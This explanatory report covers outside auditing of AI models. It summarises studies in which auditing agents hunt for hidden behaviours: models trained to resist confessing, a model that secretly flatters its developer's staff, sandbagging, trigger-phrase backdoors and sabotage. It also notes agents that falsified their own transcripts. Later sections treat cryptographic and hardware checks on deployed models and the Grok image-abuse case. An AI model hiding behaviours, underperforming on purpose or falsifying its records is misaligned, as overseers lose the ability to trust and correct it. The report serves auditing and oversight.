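| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, although they allow more than a chat window does. They worked only when a second AI model wrote the agent a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own, all three did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

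White-box tools worked better than ordinary chat on some of the models that were easier to audit, but slightly worse on those trained most strongly against confessing. The adjustment for honesty led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other cases, a tool found the right evidence but the agent misread it. Similarly, the blue team in the sandbagging game had useful readings from its probes but didn't trust them.

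One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then knew what to test, and it found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

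Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, and a developer stands to gain from a finding that outsiders can audit its model without access to the internals. However, they released the models and the agent, so anyone can check the result. A more capable agent might also make better use of white-box tools than Haiku 4.5 did. The success rates are less impressive than they look, because an auditor who published ten accusations of which only one was true would soon lose its reputation. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

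Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two models without that training. This result is better than the blue team's, but the task was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The test also dates from January 2026, before the release of the models METR is now examining.

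### What an auditor can find out from outside

An outside auditor can measure how a product treats different groups, or how often it makes a certain kind of mistake, if the auditor can ask enough questions and the answers are genuine. The auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether they are genuine. Asking through ordinary customer accounts makes cheating harder, because the developer would have to identify the auditor's accounts or give false answers to every customer.

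Outsiders can refute the claim that a model will not help with a cyberattack, but they can't confirm it. A poor score may mean the model is hiding its ability, and access to the activations did not solve that problem for the blue team. Permission to train the model would probably help an auditor more than permission to look inside it. The developer could allow the training on its own computers without handing over the weights.

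Auditors may also need material from outside the model, such as the instructions and tools it has in real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The auditor's score for how well its test conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. More realistic conversations should make a test harder for a model to recognise, but they did not significantly change how often the models cheated.

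*AI Integrity* (2026) says black-box tests are unlikely to uncover secret loyalties or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*, where one of the hidden behaviours was a secret loyalty to Russia. This is weak evidence against *AI Integrity*, because that loyalty affected discussions of policy in general and the agent only had to raise the right subject. If a backdoor responds to a single secret phrase, an auditor could hold thousands of conversations with the model without triggering it. To have a reasonable chance of finding it, the auditor would need access to the model's internals or its training data.

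## Evidence that can be checked without taking the developer's word

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and publishes a favourable report. A customer who reads it in June needs to know whether the model now in use is the one the auditor tested. The developer can say that it is, but an ordinary customer cannot check.

The claim can be false for several reasons. The developer may have started selling a new version under the old name, or quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. It may send some requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy, or it may have kept the same weights but loosened a filter. The claim can also be false by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped its model from choosing the most likely next words, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared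 in answers to English questions, and nobody caught it for weeks. An honest developer may therefore want this check as much as its customers do.

Developers have good reason not to give outsiders a model's weights, though that would be the obvious way to check their claims. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from a British defence institute, lists model theft among seven security risks of outside access. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that would verify those claims while the weights stay secret.

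### Hashes and chained records

The simplest method starts with a hash, a short value that a standard formula computes from a file. Anyone who runs the formula on the same file gets the same value, and changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the weights. A developer can therefore publish the hash without revealing the model, which is called a cryptographic commitment. If the developer later produces a file and says it is the audited model, the auditor can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash.

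Hashing takes very little compute, but in June somebody has to hash the weights that the servers have loaded. If the developer's staff do it, the auditor has only their word that they hashed the right file. A dishonest developer could keep the March file in storage and hash it whenever anyone asked.

A hash also covers only what went into it. If the auditor hashed only the weights, the developer could loosen a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions without changing the hash. To commit to the whole product, the developer has to include the filters and instructions in the hash too.

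A log can record what happened between March and June. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The example below is invented and uses four-character hashes, though real ones often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March: auditor tested the weights with hash 51ab | none | 9f2c |
| 2 | 20 April: filter now blocks requests scoring above 0.8 instead of 0.6 | 9f2c | 03de |
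| 3 | 1 June: the weights with hash 51ab are answering customers | 03de | b740 |

Suppose in July the developer rewrites entry 2 to hide the looser filter. The hash of entry 2 changes, so it no longer matches the 03de inside entry 3. The developer can update entry 3 to match, but then the hash of entry 3 is no longer b740, and an auditor who saved b740 in June will notice. If nobody outside the company saved it, the developer can rewrite the whole chain undetected, so the latest hash has to be stored somewhere the developer can't alter it, such as a public register.

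The chain shows that nobody changed an entry after an outsider saved the hash, but not that the entry was true. The developer could have lied in entry 3 on 1 June, and if it swapped the model on 15 May without recording it, the chain would have no visible gap. A chained log would also have preserved the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified in their own transcripts in July.

The developer has to agree to keep the log, publish hashes as it goes, and let someone compare the entries with the servers. Publishing hashes early is useful even without that comparison, because it commits the developer to one account before the developer knows what an auditor will ask.

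### Tests inside a sealed processor

To connect the hash with the running service, somebody or something has to observe the server, and some processors can do this. They run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs a statement of what it loaded, called an attestation, with this key. Anyone can check the signature using information that the chip's maker publishes.

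Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to bring together a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want the auditor to copy the weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions. For the claim about March and June, their method would work like this:

1. In March an enclave starts up with software that both sides can inspect. It creates an encryption key, and the chip attests that the key belongs to that software.
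2. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it. The auditor sends its test code and questions in the same way.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. In June the customer service also runs in an enclave. The enclave hashes the weights that the developer loads, compares the hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ.
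5. Each answer arrives with a signed statement linking the model, the customer's question, the answer and the result from March.

This would come close to proving the claim for every answer. A customer who received a dangerous answer could also take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

The customer still has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of such processors, so an attestation is only as reliable as the chip that produces it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' chips, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But the developer's secrets would then be on all of them, and compromising one chip would be enough to leak the weights.

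An attestation also doesn't show whether the test was any good. Running a test inside an enclave doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test. The enclave releases only an overall result, so the auditor can't follow up on strange answers, which is often how auditors find problems. If the developer runs its filters outside the enclave, the attestation doesn't cover them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that they quantised to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

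| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining overhead came from using an ordinary processor. Based on the figures in the paper's table, the run with the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on a graphics processor. The paper's text gives the total as 21.7 times, but that ratio fits the run without the enclave.

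Sealing slows newer chips much less than older ones. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a similar small model on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own sealed mode. Sealing reduced output by about 15% when the chip served one request at a time, and by less than 3% when it served 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy company would use it. However, Schnabl and colleagues noted that the sealed mode did not yet work across several graphics processors, and the largest models need many.

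Quantising brings back a version of the original problem, because if customers get the full model, the March audit tested a slightly different one. The enclave can attest that the quantised version came from the fuller one, but their test scores differed. On the general-knowledge test, the quantised model in the enclave scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the fuller version on the graphics processor, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

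The developer must agree to run the service its customers use on suitable chips and to let outsiders inspect the software that the attestation covers. Cai and colleagues think this would require open-source components, but a developer may regard the software that serves its models as a trade secret.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. The developer does a calculation that involves secret numbers, publishes the result, and attaches a short proof that the calculation was done correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers beyond what the result gives away. In June, for example, the developer could attach a proof to an answer showing that weights matching the published March hash produced that answer from the question asked.

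The main idea can be explained with polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. The developer encodes its calculation as a polynomial, and a wrong calculation gives a different polynomial from the right one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at most at *d* points. If the degree is a million and the point is chosen at random from many trillions of trillions, comparing the polynomials at that one point will almost certainly reveal the difference. The person checking therefore has very little to do, but the developer has to do far more work than the original calculation took.

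*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applied this to training as well as to answers. Under its method, ZkAudit, the developer publishes hashes of its training data and trains the model on the data in a random order that it didn't choose. It then publishes a hash of the final weights, with proofs that each step of the training was correct. Later, an auditor sends a program to run on the data and weights, for example to check whether the training data contains anything very similar to a particular photograph. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer with a proof.

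They also considered having several parties compute the training jointly without showing each other their data. They estimated that this could require sending 5 petabytes of data for one eight-layer network, at a cost of $450,000.

ZkAudit was cheap for small models. To check whether a film recommender was ranking an item lower than it should, the proofs cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within 1 point. Checking a set of 1,020 flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommender twice to find out how a change in its inputs would alter its recommendations. The special arithmetic that the proofs need also reduced the image classifiers' accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

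But these were tiny models. A proof for one training step on one photograph took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes to produce, and about a hundredth of a second to check. Karvonen and colleagues cite measurements from 2024 and 2025 for language models. One system took about 44 minutes to produce a proof for each token from a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), and another took a little over 13 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion. At the second system's rate, a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 days of proving, plus 23 days to generate the commitments.

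*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still describes such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and proposes sealed processors instead. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full proofs suit audits on demand, where the checker wants to rely on cryptography alone. It recommends sampling for services with heavy traffic, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it. An auditor could combine proofs with sampling by picking a few of the model's answers from June at random and demanding a proof for each, but with a large model even that would be too slow today.

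ZkAudit has other limits besides cost. It reveals the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which developers of leading models often keep secret. It also can't detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the training data, because the proof would still correctly confirm that the model was trained on them. The developer must also agree to each question, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a developer may refuse to run a program that would reveal its data.

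### Comparing the answers from outside

An auditor can also compare the answers customers get in June with answers known to come from the audited model. This needs no cooperation from the developer beyond an ordinary account. Much of the research is about companies that resell access to other developers' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one.

Cai and colleagues tried the obvious tests and found most of them weak. They trained programs to tell the text of four models from the text of quantised versions of the same models, and the programs were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach was about 98% accurate at telling completely different models apart. Asking a model to identify itself also worked badly. The answers usually identified the model's family but not its size, and a hidden instruction could make the model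 give a false answer.

A more careful test collects many answers to the same prompts from both sources and calculates whether the difference could be due to chance. For some large models, it could detect when a provider had completely replaced the model with a quantised version. But when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

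Word probabilities are a much better signal, because they shift with even small changes to the weights. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison, and the developer can stop providing the probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI gave customers the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic gave none.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used only text output to detect when one language model had been substituted for another. When asked to pick a random number from a list, a model tends to favour certain numbers, and different models have different favourites. The same is true of letters and colours. They put five such questions to a model repeatedly, 250 requests in all, and compared the pattern of its choices with a stored pattern from a trusted source. They tested all 240 possible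 substitutions among 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and report high detection rates. For the four models whose costs they analysed, one audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

The auditor could record the pattern in March, while it was certain which model it was testing, and repeat the questions in June. At this price it could repeat them every week, but the test has a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, so over 13 weeks an honest developer would have about an even chance of failing at least once. The auditor would need a stricter threshold, or a second test after each failure.

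A failed test doesn't show what changed. Miao and colleagues found that some models failed after only a minor change in settings, although their weights were the same. They state that the test measures behaviour and can't distinguish a swapped model from an added tool or a new hidden instruction.

A pass can also mislead. A small amount of extra training might make a model more likely to write malicious code without changing the number it picks most often. A developer could also recognise requests for random numbers and send them to the March model.

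### Repeating the model's work

It is harder for a developer to fool an auditor who recomputes the model's output. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is and then picks one using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same weights, question, settings and seed should therefore pick the same tokens.

In practice, a model run again on the same input picks almost the same tokens. Computers round numbers as they add them up, so the total can vary slightly with the order of the additions, which depends on the chip and on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same question produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs, although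 the model was always supposed to pick the most likely token.

Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by working from the finished answer. The verifier runs the question and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the copy would have picked at each position. More than 98% match the answer. Where they don't, the verifier measures how close the copy came to picking the answer's token. A near tie suggests rounding, and a wide gap suggests different weights or settings. The verifier then averages these gaps over many tokens.

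Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. It distinguished a heavily quantised model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, storing the model's working memory less precisely. For the largest model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the answers when the honest comparison runs came from a mixture of chips, but it could when the verifier used the same set-up as the provider.

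The check requires no extra computation from the developer, which only has to use agreed seeds. Checking an answer also takes the verifier less computing time than generating it did, often running three to five times as fast, because a computer can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once.

A variant compares a compressed record of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect heavy quantisation. But the developer must save that record as the model runs, and the record shows only that the audited model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. The developer could write an answer by other means and run it through the audited model afterwards. That would take at least as much computing as using the right model, so a developer would not do it to save money but might do it to hide something.

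The verifier needs the weights, which is the main obstacle with a closed model. The developer could keep a verification computer on its premises, where the auditor would load the March weights, confirm their hash and feed in June's questions and answers. One of the researchers works at Anthropic. Developers can also use such a tool themselves to catch bugs in their services.

A mismatch isn't always evidence of cheating. When Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place, its answers would fail the check even though Anthropic had done what it promised. The auditor would therefore also have to know and check the rules that determine which model handles each request.

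### How many answers to check

An auditor can't recompute everything, but a modest sample goes a long way. Suppose the developer swaps a fraction *f* of its answers, and the auditor picks *n* answers at random and checks them. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being genuine, so the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one swapped answer is therefore

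1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the developer swaps 1% of its answers, 300 checks catch at least one with a probability of about 95%.

| Share of answers swapped | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

It makes almost no difference whether the developer gave a million answers in June or a billion. But the formula depends on several assumptions that a determined developer would attack.

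Most importantly, the developer must not be able to tell which answers the auditor will check. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The auditor would then catch nothing, however many answers it checked, because all of them would come from the genuine model. The auditor can avoid this by waiting until the developer has committed to a log of all June's questions and answers, then picking from it using random numbers that neither side controls. The log has to be complete, and customers could help test that by looking for their own conversations in it.

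The auditor also has to sample the answers that matter. If one request in 10,000 concerns hacking and the developer swaps only the answers to those requests, 300 checks across all requests have about a 3% chance of finding a swapped answer. Sampling only hacking requests would work better, but somebody has to sort the requests first.

The formula also holds only if every check of a swapped answer detects the swap. If checks detect only half of the swaps, the auditor needs 600 checks instead of 300. This matters for recomputation because detecting a subtle change takes thousands of tokens, and many answers are shorter than that. The auditor can pool tokens from many answers, but a pooled test can miss a change that affects only a few of those answers.

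The formula also assumes that genuine answers always pass. If 1% of them fail because of rounding, an auditor should expect three failures in 300 checks from an honest developer, so a single failure is not evidence of dishonesty.

If all 300 answers pass, the auditor can report that the audit would very probably have caught the developer if it had swapped the model for 1% or more of its answers, but not that the developer never swapped it. The audit requires the auditor to process real customers' conversations. The developer therefore needs a lawful way to share them or customers who volunteer theirs, though volunteers are not a random sample.

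### Recording the conditions of the audit

In June nobody can compare the service with the audited model if the March report doesn't say precisely what the auditor tested. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way of recording this. An audit card covers six topics, and for each one the auditor should explain its choices, state its assumptions and admit the limitations. For the example, a card might look like this:

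| Topic | What the March report would say |
|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and earlier work |
| What | The weights with hash 51ab, with the filters and instructions in use on 4 March; the findings lapse if any of these changes |
| How | The tests, and why their scores bear on the claim |
| Access and resources | Three weeks on the developer's premises; weights, but no customer records |
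| Integrity | How the developer chose the auditor, and who paid |
| Review | Who checked the methods, and where to report an error |

The condition in the second row matters most for the claim about June. Staufer and colleagues want auditors to say what would make their findings out of date, such as substantial further training or changed components. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. In the invented log, the March audit would have lapsed on 20 April, when the developer loosened the filter, even though the weights still had the same hash in June.

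Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside groups. A report got 2 for covering a topic thoroughly, 1 for covering it briefly and 0 for leaving it out. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Readers could usually find out what was tested, but not how much the evaluators could see or who had paid them. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report on a badly run audit could get full marks if it described the audit fully and honestly.

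An auditor can write a card quickly, but readers still have to take the auditor's word for what it says. The card also needs the developer's consent if the contract keeps the terms of access confidential. Staufer and colleagues accept that developers may redact some details.

### What is in use and what exists only in papers

Hashing is routine in software, and auditors who already work inside a developer could start using it now. They could hash the weights, filters and instructions during the audit, then return later to hash what the servers had loaded and compare the two. They would still depend on the company to show them the right servers.

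Processors that can attest to what they run are on sale, and as of early 2025 they included Nvidia's last two generations of AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a cloud service for AI whose software outsiders can inspect. But their system, which ties an audit result to each answer, is a prototype that they tested on one small model. AAL-4, the top level of audit, relies on hardware checks and tamper-evident logs. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically feasible, and they recommend that the leading developers start with pilots.

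Token-DiFR works with vLLM, a common open-source program for running models, and Karvonen and colleagues have tried it on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone who downloads a trusted copy of a model with public weights can do the same. For a closed model, the developer would have to set up the verification computer. Zero-knowledge proofs for models of that size exist only in papers.

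A customer who wants to check a closed model in June without asking the developer can only compare its answers with earlier ones. Miao and colleagues' method of comparison costs a few cents, but the customer also needs a record of how the model behaved in March, from someone who knew for certain which model it was.

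## Testing Grok without its maker's permission, and the legal risk to testers

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the AI chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok has a public account on X, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and the chatbot would post the altered picture publicly. Grok's maker, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), also owned X. Within a month, two nonprofits and a newspaper had measured the problem. They did not need the company's permission because the pictures were public.

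Few AI products do this. To test an ordinary chatbot, an outsider has to open an account, accept the developer's terms, and try to make the model misbehave, which the terms usually forbid. American law only partially protects such testers.

### How outsiders counted the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Red Hot Cyber reports that researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify whether each image was sexualised and estimate how old the person looked, then checked the images of children by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised and that 101 of those probably showed children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images,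 CCDH estimated that Grok posted 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

Those totals are less precise than they look. In a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would shift the estimate of three million by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

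Mistakes by the classifier could matter more. Red Hot Cyber gives its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that were correctly flagged with the share of all sexualised images that were found, as 95%. With that score, the estimated total could be about 10% too high or too low. Checking the images of children by hand removes false alarms but does not find images the model missed, so the estimate for children is more likely to be too low.

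CCDH's definition of a sexualized image also affects its total. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition would include the picture of himself in a bikini that Elon Musk posted on 31 December. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The three million is therefore a count of images, and the number of victims or crimes could be quite different.

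Conger and colleagues made their own estimate for the New York Times. The European nonprofit AI Forensics had already published one in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026).

| | CCDH | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000 | 20,000, from an incomplete collection |
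| Classifier | GPT-4.1-mini | Two AI models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Checked by hand | Images of children | A selection | 100 images, plus those of people who looked 18 or younger |
| What counted | Sexualised men, women and children | Sexualised women | People in minimal clothing |
| Result | 65%, or about 3 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted from 31 December to 8 January | 53%, with no overall total |

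The percentages differ partly because the teams counted different things on different dates. All three used different classifiers and found that the problem was very large, so a fault in one classifier can't explain that finding.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, which give some indication of whether the original posters had consented. About 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. Other users replied to pictures that teenagers had posted of themselves by asking for sexual versions, and Grok complied in every example the report gives. Bouchaud found 30 images of young people in minimal clothing, some of them small children.

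Because the posts were public, outsiders could also check whether X had fixed the problem. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by 13 and 14 January fewer than 10% of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January people could still open 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample.

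### What the posts could not show

The posts could not show whether Grok complied because xAI's safeguards failed or because xAI had none for this kind of request. A sample of images that Grok produced also doesn't show how many requests it refused. Testing from outside usually has both limits.

Outsiders also couldn't tell whether anyone at the company had foreseen the problem. According to AI Forensics, X's published risk assessments listed generative AI as a source of risk but did not mention Grok. Only the company or someone with access to its files would know of any internal warning.

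Outsiders couldn't see most private use of Grok either. Conger and colleagues report that in late January people could still make sexual images on Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most contained nudity or sexual activity, often far more explicit than anything on X. But outsiders had no complete record of private conversations to sample from, so nobody can tell from these 2,000 how common such requests were.

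### How the company and the authorities responded

Musk said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. About five days later, X limited image generation to paying users. In mid-January, it said it would stop the Grok account from making images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Tabahriti reports in *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent* that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

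Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. The same day, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed it mainly to X's duties on illegal content but had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

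Ofcom has powers that CCDH and AI Forensics lack, and has used them to find out how X assessed the risk of illegal content and decided what to do about users' reports. But British law did not let Ofcom investigate how people made illegal images on the standalone Grok service. The company has nevertheless restricted that service after talks with Ofcom, and British users can no longer use its image tools to make pornography.

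In the European Union, the Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened an investigation later that month. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the outcome was still pending on 3 December, four weeks before the order was due to expire.

French authorities began investigating the images on 2 January. On 3 February, police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section has since written in a book that Musk should be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

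California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok and X on 23 November, accusing them of presenting Grok as safer than it was. CCDH had no official role, but Libnanews' *Grok* reports that Virginia's complaint cites its estimate of three million images. The courts have not ruled on either case, and the company says it condemns sexual content involving minors and explicit images made without consent.

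### Account bans and breach of contract

A developer's simplest response to an unwelcome tester is to close the tester's account, which does not require going to court. In December 2023 Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films. He opened another account to continue, and the company banned that one too. A developer may have no way of telling a tester from someone who wants the forbidden output.

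A developer can also sue for breach of its terms. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI is suing a user it accuses of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. A tester checking whether the safeguards work would have to try much the same things.

X had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research, accusing the group of breaking X's terms by scraping (automatically collecting) posts for reports on hate speech and misinformation. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says X also accused CCDH of breaking federal computer-misuse law. X blamed the reports for driving away advertisers and wanted CCDH to pay for the lost revenue.

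A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH in March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and that X could not use a contract claim to recover losses from advertisers' reactions to a report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* says the institute and three other groups had argued against using such claims to punish criticism.

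The ruling helps researchers, but it did not establish that they may ignore terms of service. A company might succeed if it sued over costs caused by the scraping itself, such as extra load on its servers. X's appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate in January 2026.

A win in one country may not prevent a lawsuit in another. X is also suing Media Matters, an American watchdog, in Ireland for defamation. A judge in California blocked that case, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it, according to Varona (2025), *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*.

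Researchers can avoid scraping if the platform gives them the data. EU law entitles some researchers to this data, but Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how X refused a request from the research group AlgorithmWatch.

### When breaking the terms becomes a computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. For years prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms exceeded authorised access, which would have made many ordinary users criminals.

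*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) dealt with this question for researchers. Academics wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited fake profiles, so the academics asked a court to protect them from prosecution. The judge held that merely breaking such terms would not be a crime under the Act. Other courts do not have to follow this decision because a trial court made it.

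The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court decided that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. Under this ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

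This helps someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account. The developer lets the tester send messages to the model, and a message that gets it to write malicious code does not obviously open a closed part of the computer. The tester's position is weaker if the message makes the model reveal another customer's files. It is also less clear after a ban, because a tester who returns under a new name knows that the company has withdrawn permission. The Court expressly left open whether a contract can make part of a computer off limits or whether a technical barrier is required.

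Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a future administration could change this policy, and companies can still sue. The policy also covers only research into security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a model for racial bias or sexualised images.

### The ban on breaking technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Doing so can be illegal even if the person copies nothing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

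An existing exemption covers good-faith security research if the researcher lawfully acquired the device that runs the software or has permission from the owner of the computer system. Someone who takes apart their own phone can rely on it. A commercial chatbot usually runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so a researcher who relied on this exemption to test one would still need permission.

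In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Register recommended against it, mainly because Section 1201 did not seem to be causing the problem, and the Librarian followed that advice. Researchers had complained about account bans and limits on use, which come from companies' control over their own services, and an exemption would not have removed them.

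The refusal was only a partial defeat for testers, because it suggests that many common ways of testing a model do not violate Section 1201. But the Register's view does not bind courts, so a cautious university lawyer might still want an explicit exemption. The 2024 exemptions expire in October 2027. In the rulemaking to replace them, petitioners would need to show that a technical lock, and not just worry about a contract, had prevented specific research.

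### When the test result is itself illegal

CCDH and AI Forensics counted images that other people had asked Grok to make. If they had instead asked Grok for sexual images of children to test whether it would refuse, they could have committed a crime each time it produced one.

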